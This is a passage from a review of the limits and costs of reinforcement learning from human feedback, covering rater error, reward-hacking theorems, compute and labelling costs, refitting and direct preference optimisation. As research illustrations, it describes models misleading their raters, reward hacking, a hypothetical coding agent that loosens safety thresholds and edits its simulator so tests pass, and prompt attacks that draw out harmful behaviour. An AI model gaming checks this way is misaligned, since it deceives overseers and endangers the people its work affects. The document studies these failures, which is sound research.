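Even a consistent rater can miss something important. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, despite having unlimited time. Models were much weaker then, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that more time isn't always enough. Casper and colleagues also cite a case in which raters watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of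 reaching for the object.

Xing separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice are

$$\eta+\beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a fully attentive rater would see, $\beta$ is the attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is any bias, such as a preference for longer answers. With no bias, the better answer has only a 52.5% chance of winning when the difference is 2 and attention is 0.05, and the same chance when the difference is 0.1 and attention is full, at 1. Because the win rates are the same, the reward model can't distinguish the two cases and learns a small gap in both.

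Low attention also makes comparisons much less informative. In this example, deciding which answer is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 comparisons. With a tenth of the attention, it takes at least 32,400.

Uneven attention across comparisons can change the order of the fitted scores, whereas equal attention would only shrink them in proportion. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A's strengths are hard to notice. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but B gets the highest fitted score because its average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%. Xing's Chatbot Arena results are consistent with uneven attention but don't show that it caused the cycles.

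### Which of these problems have eased?

Casper and colleagues divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address, and fundamental ones, which only a method other than RLHF could overcome. They acknowledge that the distinction isn't sharp. For human feedback, the tractable problems include unrepresentative raters, careless mistakes, and raters who can't see everything relevant. The fundamental problems include tasks that are too hard for people to judge, models that can mislead raters, and the trade-off between rich feedback and cheap feedback. They also consider it a fundamental problem that one reward function can't represent a diverse society, though they describe this as a limitation of AI alignment in general.

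Some of the tractable problems have eased, at least in research. PRISM collected the views of 1,500 people from 75 countries (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026), so developers can now find out how much their choice of raters matters. Careless mistakes have been harder to reduce. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that traits such as demographics and ideology hardly predicted it, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

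Hard tasks have become easier to judge where a program can check the answers. This fits the 2023 classification, because training with such checks no longer relies on human judgement. The problem remains for open-ended advice, and so does the risk that training teaches a model to mislead its raters.

Better tools for raters could help with the rest, and collecting more quick comparisons is a poor substitute for them. Developers can repeat some questions to measure consistency, or let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer. Strength ratings would at least distinguish a loss of 10 from a loss of 0.1, though people use such scales differently and answering takes more effort. By Xing's argument, a tool helps if it draws raters' attention to differences they would otherwise miss.

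### More than one score

If one score can't represent everyone, developers can fit several. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over people's differences leads to inaccurate rewards for subgroups. Their method learns a separate reward function for each user, and they found that it predicted preferences more accurately on datasets with diverse users.

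In the 60–40 example, a personalised system could give A to the people who gain from it and B to everyone else, raising the average value from −3.4 to +0.6. This works only if the system can tell which group a user belongs to and if the answer affects nobody else. Personal scores can't determine whether a chatbot should help someone harm a third person. Personalisation also depends on each person having steady preferences to learn.

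Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one reward model for everyone but have it predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. They tested this on Anthropic's public dataset, where raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time.

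One version of the new model did worse, at 32%, when the researchers used its average score, but the rate fell to 13% when they used the bottom 1% of its predicted range. The improvement therefore came from being cautious about disputed answers. That version was 66% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But the new model still learns only from comparisons, which don't show whether the minority in the 60–40 example loses 10 or 0.1.

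### Can a rough model of choice be good enough?

Defenders of the standard approach can accept much of this and still use the approach. A single score fitted the Chatbot Arena votes almost perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. Developers can also model each rater's reliability separately, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the extra parameters don't distinguish a rater with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on the wording.

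Training only needs a reward model good enough to improve the answers, and InstructGPT's results show that a rough one can be. But a guarantee that bounds the shortfall in "true reward" means little if people's choices don't come from a single reward. Developers can avoid assuming a single reward by bounding how often people prefer the new policy's answers to the reference model's, which Xu and colleagues' method estimates. That bound would describe real choices, but it would still count a policy that always gives answer A as an improvement on one that always gives B, since 60% of people prefer A.

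## Is a guarantee impossible in principle?

Several theorems that seem to rule out any guarantee for RLHF each rule out only a specific one and leave weaker guarantees possible. For example, one theorem rules out a guarantee that a model will never give a harmful answer, and another rules out one that raising the reward model's score will never lower the true reward.

### Training makes bad answers rare but not impossible

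The best KL-penalised policy multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential, which is always above zero. It can therefore still give any answer that the reference model could give. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model scores that answer 5 units below the usual one. At a KL weight of 1, its new probability is

$$\frac{0.001\times e^{-5}}{0.999+0.001\times e^{-5}}\approx 0.0000067,$$

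or about 7 in a million. Training has made the answer about 150 times rarer, but a billion answers to such prompts would still include some 6,700 harmful ones.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, state a theorem about "support-preserving" training methods, under which every answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. If the harmful answers to a prompt have a positive total probability before training, they still do afterwards, because training multiplies each answer's probability by a positive factor. The theorem covers both KL-penalised reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. It does not cover methods that set some probabilities to exactly zero, such as a rule that discards all but the most likely next words.

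A standard language model trained without RLHF, only to imitate perfect answers, would have this property too, because its last layer gives every possible next word a probability above zero. The theorem also sets no minimum for the remaining probability. With a KL weight of 0.1, the same 5-unit gap would cut the harmful answer's probability to about 2 in $10^{25}$, so low that nobody would ever see it. But this requires the reward model to give the harmful answer a low score.

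So training alone can't guarantee zero harm, but the theorem allows a guarantee that harm stays below some small rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 7 in a million, people would have to read about 430,000 independent answers and find none harmful.

Dutt and colleagues also argue that filters with limited computing power can't remove the remaining harm. One proof uses ideas from cryptography to construct harmful answers that no fast filter can recognise without a secret key. Another gives a minimum harm rate proportional to $d/m$, where $d$ measures how complex the harmful category is and $m$ is the number of queries the filter makes, so the minimum shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. Neither limit applies to a filter that refuses every prompt.

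Dutt and colleagues put filters around several models and gave them adversarial prompts. With the best filter for Nemotron-3-Super, the largest model in their results, the share of harmful answers fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 queries and 9% with 64. The rate was still falling for every combination of model and filter they list, although they describe it as a plateau above zero. They used keyword rules rather than human judges to classify answers as harmful.

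Attackers can write prompts that make a rare answer likely, so a harm rate measured on ordinary prompts gives no assurance about the prompts they write. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives an early proof of this kind. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, and proves that a long enough prompt can bring out the ill-behaved part, however small its starting weight. If that weight is 7 in a million, and each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds by $e$, 12 sentences raise the weight to just over 50%. The proof assumes that the model divides in this way and that the two parts stay distinguishable as the prompt grows. Limiting the length of prompts or screening them could block the attack.

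### When feedback can't tell two worlds apart

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that is unreliable on a small share $\alpha$ of prompts, the "hard" ones. There are two possible worlds, and on hard prompts the better answer in one is the worse answer in the other. In the proof, people choose a given answer to a hard prompt with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in the first world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the second. On all other prompts their choices are coin flips. Let $\gamma$ be the average reward lost by using the policy meant for the wrong world. After $n$ queries, any learning method has a shortfall, in at least one of the two worlds, of at least

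$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)},\qquad \kappa(\varepsilon)=4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon)\approx 8\varepsilon^2.$$

Only choices on hard prompts help show which world is real. About $\alpha n$ of the prompts are hard, and each adds at most $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ to the KL divergence between the records that the two worlds would produce. As long as the total is small, the records are hard to tell apart, so any method will sometimes pick the wrong world and lose $\gamma$.

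If 1% of prompts are hard and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the shortfall is at least $0.20\gamma$ after 1,000 queries and $0.09\gamma$ after 5,000. After 50,000 queries the bound is only $0.00001\gamma$. The theorem therefore constrains learners with few queries but doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable.

Now suppose that an oracle can say which prompts are hard. The learner skips all the others, asks people about the hard ones and goes with the majority. Gaikwad proves that this brings the shortfall down to $\eta$ after drawing an average of at most

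$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

prompts. To reach 1% of $\gamma$ in the same example, the learner goes through about 92,000 prompts but asks people about only 920 of them. Without the oracle, a simple majority vote over all prompts would need about 9 million comparisons for the same assurance, because the coin flips drown out the signal. A cleverer method might need far fewer, so the theorem doesn't show that an oracle is necessary. The paper's figures are placeholders for simulations, so its case rests on the proofs.

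The paper's definitions describe a harder problem than the one its proof solves. Under them, people favour the "truly better action" with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in the first world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the second, but the better answer also changes between the worlds. Suppose answer A is better in the first world, and people choose it 55% of the time. In the second world, B is better and people choose it 45% of the time, so they again choose A 55% of the time. The records are identical, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two worlds, even if we know which prompts are hard.

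More data can make up for weak feedback if the feedback is correct on average. If people's choices may be systematically wrong, developers need other evidence, such as fact checks or records of what happened to users who followed the model's advice.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives another limit from how much people's feedback can convey. Suppose a person wants one of $M$ equally likely things, each needing a different answer, and the feedback carries $C$ bits of information about which one it is. The chance of a wrong answer is then at least

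$$1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of information, the limit is 50%. More informative feedback about this person's wish can lower it, but more labels about other people's wishes can't. The proof uses targets constructed to be clearly distinct, so it doesn't show how often real requests are this hard to convey.

### When is a proxy reward unhackable?

A proxy reward is one that stands in for the true reward, as a reward model's score does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards "hackable" if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In symbols, there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

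$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is a policy's average reward. Ranking every answer correctly isn't enough to prevent this, as an invented example shows:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A policy that gives A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both the proxy reward and the true reward. A policy that always gives B averages 0.6 on the proxy but 0.5 on the true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

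Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens with almost any proxy if policies can vary freely, even within a small region. The only exceptions are proxies that rate all policies equally and proxies that rank them in the same order as the true reward. For a chatbot, a proxy gives the same order exactly when it equals the true reward times a positive constant, plus a shift that may depend on the prompt.

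The proof relies on average reward being a weighted sum, with the policy's probabilities as weights. Each average reward therefore rises in one fixed direction in the space of policies. Unless the two rewards share the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, and among those within a small KL divergence of the reference model, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

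The theorem doesn't apply to finite sets of policies. If the only policies in the example are always A, always B and always C, the proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set there is an unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy the true order or rate every policy equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their proof: the frequencies with which the policies take each action in each situation must not all lie on one line. But neither paper shows that a reward model fitted to human comparisons would be such a proxy.

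Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the example, a policy that fully maximises the proxy always gives A, and this policy is also the best by the true reward.

A much weaker guarantee may be enough for developers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable when the only policies considered are the reference policy and the policy with the highest proxy reward. So if the second policy has the higher proxy reward, its true reward is no lower than the reference policy's.

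### Optimising over a vast number of outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) look at very capable systems that pursue a fixed objective in the world. One of their examples is a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid this trick, but the agent might find millions of others.

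In a simple version of their argument, possible outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be reachable. The designer has to score every outcome before knowing which group that is. In each group 1% of outcomes are safe, and the agent will pick the reachable outcome with the highest score. For that outcome to be safe half the time, the scores must contain about 2.3 bits of information about the designer's wishes for each group, or 2.3 million bits in total. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit.

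The general theorem says that a safe proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. $V$ is the lowest acceptable average reward, and $v$ is slightly above what an agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated objective. $\mathrm{Bern}(V)$ is a coin that comes up heads with probability $V$. In the simple version, $p$ is one in a million, $V$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 0.01.

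A few million bits is less data than a typical photo contains. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the real requirement is prohibitive because they think describing one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first choices could not be achieved.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one way of causing a blackout is bad reveals nothing about other ways. Human judgements generalise much better than that. A second theorem allows clusters of outcomes with identical rewards, and $p$ becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. If the agent could reach some cluster half the time, the requirement in the simple version would fall to about 5 bits. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together, which would keep $p$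 small. The information also needn't come from comparisons, since pretraining text contains a great deal about what people value.

Another way to get a guarantee is to limit how strongly the agent optimises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, this can produce a better policy than an uninformed one, even when the proxy contains very little information. They don't show how a developer would find the right limit.

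Aouad and colleagues use a similar model to study the average gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each answer has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt. If the KL divergence is at most $K$, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

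With $p=0.01$ and a large enough $K$, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.3 standard deviations, and a million allow up to 4.5. In this model, scarce feedback limits the improvement but doesn't necessarily cause a catastrophe. A formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a gold model.

Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether their conclusion applies to systems whose parameters stay fixed after training, which include many deployed AI systems. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise anything when people use it, though some researchers worry that it might behave as if it did.

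### Do worst cases describe ordinary training?

The main objection to all these theorems is that they show a bad case exists, not that training is likely to reach it. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

The objection is weaker because training searches for high scores rather than picking policies at random, which makes it more likely to find overrated answers, as the overoptimisation experiments showed. But training also starts from a reasonable model and usually stops early, so it may never get near the policies in the proofs.

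The choice of baseline also matters. Most of the sample-size theorems bound how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a policy can fall well short of the best and still be useful. The worst possible policy isn't a much better baseline, because it is the one a malicious agent would follow, and they are concerned with an agent that causes harm while pursuing something else.

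They propose two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what happens if nobody deploys the system, and the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In the toy example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 7 has done slight damage, while one that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half the value that existed without it.

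Existing evidence doesn't settle how often proxies fail. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on hand-made proxy rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Pan and colleagues built those proxies to study the problem, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary RLHF fails.

To estimate that rate, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary training runs, including the successful ones. People would rate answers from successive versions of each policy. Researchers could then count how often the ratings fell while the machine score rose, and how often they fell below the starting model's. Skalse and colleagues suggest a similar measure, which would weight each policy that the proxy misranks by how likely training is to encounter it.

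Researchers could also test the theorems' assumptions. Experts could examine a random sample of prompts to estimate how many are hard in Gaikwad's sense and check whether most raters choose the wrong answer on them. Researchers could also train a reward model on some kinds of outcome and test how well it predicts people's ratings of new kinds. Poor predictions would suggest the independence assumption of Marklund and colleagues is closer to the truth than it looks.

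If many ordinary training runs produced a model worse than the one they started from, bad cases would be common. Even if hardly any did, developers would still have to worry about attackers, who choose their prompts to find the worst case.

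## What does refitting cost, and what does it buy?

When a policy's answers no longer match what people want, developers can refit the reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that this is often needed because the policy has improved, while the reward model learned mostly from the initial model's low-scoring answers.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) observed this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. Then they trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed well for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The test can't reveal errors that both models share, but it requires no new human ratings.

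Refitting can also follow a change in the written rules for how models should behave. Lambert notes that OpenAI and Anthropic keep updating theirs, and comparisons made under old rules may contradict new ones. Refitting can also follow users' discovery of a fault, as in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT start flattering users.

How much developers must redo depends on the fault. Some of Bai and colleagues' early policies told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. They partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training, which required a new policy but no new labels. The reward model still had learned little about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like, because raters had picked the more harmful answer in each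 pair. To fix that, the researchers would have had to collect new comparisons in which people picked the best answer, then train a new reward model and another policy.

Any new policy also needs new tests, because the old results describe the old policy's answers. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful takes about 3,000 independent answers, none of them harmful. A developer who refits every week and wants that assurance each time needs people to read about 156,000 answers a year.

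### Inside one training step

Policy training takes most of the computation. Standard PPO uses four models at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model. The value model predicts the answer's final score at each point in an unfinished answer. If the prediction rises after a word, PPO makes that word more likely.

*RPEG* (2026) counts six model runs in each step. The policy writes a batch of answers. The reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the value model makes its predictions. Then the policy and the value model each get a training update. A typical run repeats this step hundreds of times, with fresh answers each time, according to *OPPO* (2025).

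*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) timed PPO on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs). The median step took 582 seconds:

| Part of the step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Writing answers | 181 |
| Updating the policy | 160 |
| Updating the value model | 151 |
| Value model's predictions | 38 |
| Everything else | 52 |

At that speed, 300 steps take two days, or 388 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). The paper's figures don't include a separate reward model or reference model, so a full RLHF step would take longer on the same machines.

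Memory was a bigger obstacle in the early years. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote that PPO used more than three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning, making PPO infeasible for most practitioners.

### What adapters and simpler algorithms save

Most of that memory problem has a cheap solution. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's large matrices and trains a small correction to them. In place of a matrix $W$ the model uses

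$$W+BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training needs extra memory for every number it changes, so it now needs far less.

Santacroce and colleagues used LoRA to reduce PPO's memory use below that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They also had several of the models share one frozen network, switching the adapter off when they needed the original model. This cut the time per sample by up to 65% compared with LoRA alone. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses adapters for the reward model as well as the policy. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training needed one A100 GPU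 instead of four, and PPO with adapters worked about as well as training the whole policy.

Adapters save less on writing answers, because the full network still has to run for every word, and this limits the gain for models that write long answers. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model spent 373 of the 462 seconds in a median step writing answers. Even if all the other work had taken no time, training would have been only 1.24 times as fast.

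Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular simplification of PPO, removes the value model. Instead, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the others in the group. *Unlocking the Critic* keeps the value model but freezes it after an initial training run and uses its predictions as the reward. Skipping the value model's updates cut the time per step by 28%, saving 107 GPU-hours over 300 steps. But the initial run took 901 GPU-hours, so a developer who didn't need it for anything else would have to refit nine times to save that much compute.

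Another option is asynchronous training, which generates the next answers while the policy is still updating. This saves time, but *HetRL* (2025) warns that it lowers accuracy, because the answers come from an out-of-date policy, and that it uses extra memory for a second copy of the policy.

Direct preference optimisation avoids the loop because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, recorded the resources used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the 32-billion-parameter chat model, direct preference optimisation took 775 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 5,706.

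### Small next to pretraining, with exceptions

Training the largest InstructGPT policy with PPO took 1.6% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 60 petaflop/s-days for the PPO stage and 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, sustained for a day.) The researchers called the cost of alignment "modest relative to pretraining".

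Those figures are from 2022. Several developers have published more recent ones, including Morrison and colleagues, *CantoneseLLM v2* and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026):

| Model | GPU-hours before reinforcement learning | GPU-hours of reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, chat version | 1,122,334 | 5,706 | 0.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version | 1,121,573 | 95,900 | 8.6% |
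| Indic-first reasoning model | about 52,500 | 763 | 1.5% |
| CantoneseLLM v2, both sizes | 327 | 1,697 | 519% |

The last two projects started from models pretrained by others, so their entries in the second column exclude pretraining, which takes the most compute. Small developers usually start this way, and reinforcement learning can easily be their largest use of compute. The Cantonese team used another 775 GPU-hours on failed attempts.

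The table is only a rough guide to RLHF, because most of this reinforcement learning used programs to check the answers. Scoring with a reward model would add computation, but ordinary chat answers would take less to generate. They are much shorter than the reasoning version's answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens (word pieces) during training. Morrison and colleagues found that generating these long answers used 87% of the energy in the reasoning version's separate post-training, while the processors assigned to updating the policy were idle about 75% of the time.

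Idle processors also make post-training's share of compute depend on the unit used to measure it. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6%, but its share of arithmetic operations, calculated from the paper's figures, was only 0.6%. At the paper's assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, post-training came to about €8,000 in total.

Run times vary just as widely. The larger Cantonese model's main reinforcement learning stage took 76 hours. Lambert says the Olmo 3 team ran reinforcement learning for 5 days, then continued for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

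These figures are for final runs, and finding settings that work takes far more compute. Across the Olmo 3 family, experiments and failed runs brought the total for reinforcement learning to 1.41 million GPU-hours, about 12 times what the final runs used. A developer who only wants to repeat a working recipe with fresh labels can avoid most of that extra compute. If the recipe caused the fault, the developer may have to redo much of the search.

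### The price of people's judgements

For an ordinary chat model, human labels can easily cost more than the computing. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs between $1 and more than $10 from a person, and less than a cent from an AI judge. At $1 to $10 each, even one human comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 reward-model prompts would have cost $33,000 to $330,000. InstructGPT's developers employed about 40 contractors and, to save money, collected only one label for most comparisons.

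Labels also take time to collect. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data company that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Developers often throw away much of the early data while they and the company sort out the instructions. The developers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. The answers that people compare should come from the current model or a closely related one, so a developer can't just collect comparisons years ahead.

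Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training leading models. They divided the combined revenue of the main labelling companies by the cost of the final training runs of a handful of models, so the figure isn't a ratio for any one model. The labelling companies have many customers and sell much more than preference comparisons. The training cost excludes experiments and failed runs, which would make it several times larger, based on Olmo 3's figures.

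Whether refitting is "costly", as Chen and colleagues complain, depends on the alternative. It is usually cheap compared with pretraining a model from scratch, but expensive compared with setting one cut-off. If a rating costs as much as a comparison, 1,000 ratings for a cut-off cost $1,000 to $10,000, and the calculation runs on a laptop. Some calibrated systems offset this saving by generating more answers every time someone uses them. A company that rents a model from another developer may be unable to refit it at all, because it has no access to the parameters.

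### Refitting every week

Bai and colleagues refit their reward models roughly once a week. They had raters compare answers from their best policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and trained new policies against those. They started a new model each time instead of continuing to train the last one. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, they also had raters talk to several versions of the policy at once.

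Raters clearly preferred the resulting policies to ones trained on the original data. But the newer policies had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings, each using about 44,000 comparisons. One used only original comparisons, while the other used equal parts original comparisons, comparisons of answers that an early reward model had selected, and comparisons of answers from the weekly policies. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

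This is good evidence that fresh comparisons help more than additional old ones, at least for helpfulness, the only quality tested. It doesn't show that refitting closes the gap between machine scores and human scores. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of the original comparisons, 70% of those between selected answers and 67% of those from the weekly policies. As the answers improved, it became harder to tell which was better. People's ratings of the new policies during training also didn't match the reward models' predictions.

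Meta did something similar for Llama 2, also roughly weekly, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Meta began with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection.

Today's developers reveal less about their routines. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data and explained how they collected it. He also says that no outsider knows how the latest models balance human and AI judgements. Morrison and colleagues say that developers almost never report the costs of post-training. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the leading companies refit, or what they spend on it.

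### How much do more comparisons help?

The best measurements of what extra labels buy come from Aouad and colleagues, in September 2026. In brief, their formula says that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

for $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$. Gao and colleagues had measured how the gain rises and falls with KL divergence, but they found no clean formula for the amount of data.

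The logarithm comes from the number of answers that people have compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data give no reason to favour an answer that nobody compared. The best of $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. More comparisons therefore help by adding draws, but each additional draw is less likely to beat the best one so far.

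To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, generated 600 answers to each with a small Qwen model, and paired the answers to make 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded its largest gain in gold score across the different numbers of answers.

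For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A curve based on $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The predicted curve also explained at least 97% of the variation for the larger proxies, and did so again when the researchers replaced best-of-N sampling with a calculation that approximates the best KL-penalised policy.

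Those results are for noise-free labels. When the researchers instead drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, the curve explained 95% to 96%.

Suppose that data are the limit and the gain is simply proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. To double the gain, a developer has to quadruple $\log M$, which means raising $M$ to the fourth power. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, that takes

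$$1{,}000^4=10^{12}$$

comparisons, or a trillion dollars' worth at a dollar each. Going from 1,000 to a million raises the gain by 41%.

The trillion figure is far outside the range of the data, though, and depends heavily on the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, but the square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. If the gain were proportional to $\log M$, doubling it would take only a million comparisons. In the full theorem, if each answer has a 1% chance of being relevant to a prompt, the upper limit doubles between 1,000 comparisons and about 10 million. In all these versions, each further improvement takes many times more data than the last.

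The formula also implies that the KL limit $K$ should grow in step with $\log M$, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons can raise the limit by $\log 10$, or about 2.3. In best-of-N sampling, that means choosing from about ten times as many answers. Raising the limit without adding labels risks overoptimisation, and extra labels may help little if the limit stays the same.

Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula with human raters or by training a policy. Their theorem also assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about the answers' rewards. Weekly refitting breaks this assumption by design, because people compare answers from each new policy, and those answers tend to be better. Bai and colleagues' fairer test held the number of comparisons fixed and still produced a better policy, so developers who can't afford a thousand times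 more labels may gain by collecting the same number on a newer model's answers.

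## Do methods without a reward model or human raters avoid these limits?

Dropping the expensive parts of RLHF would let developers refit less often or more cheaply. Some newer methods have no separate reward model, some replace the human raters, and some leave the policy's parameters unchanged. None guarantees how people would rate the answers. A program can check a narrower question exactly, such as whether code passes a set of tests.

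### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best KL-penalised policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model, and replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, gives the DPO loss:

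$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right).$$

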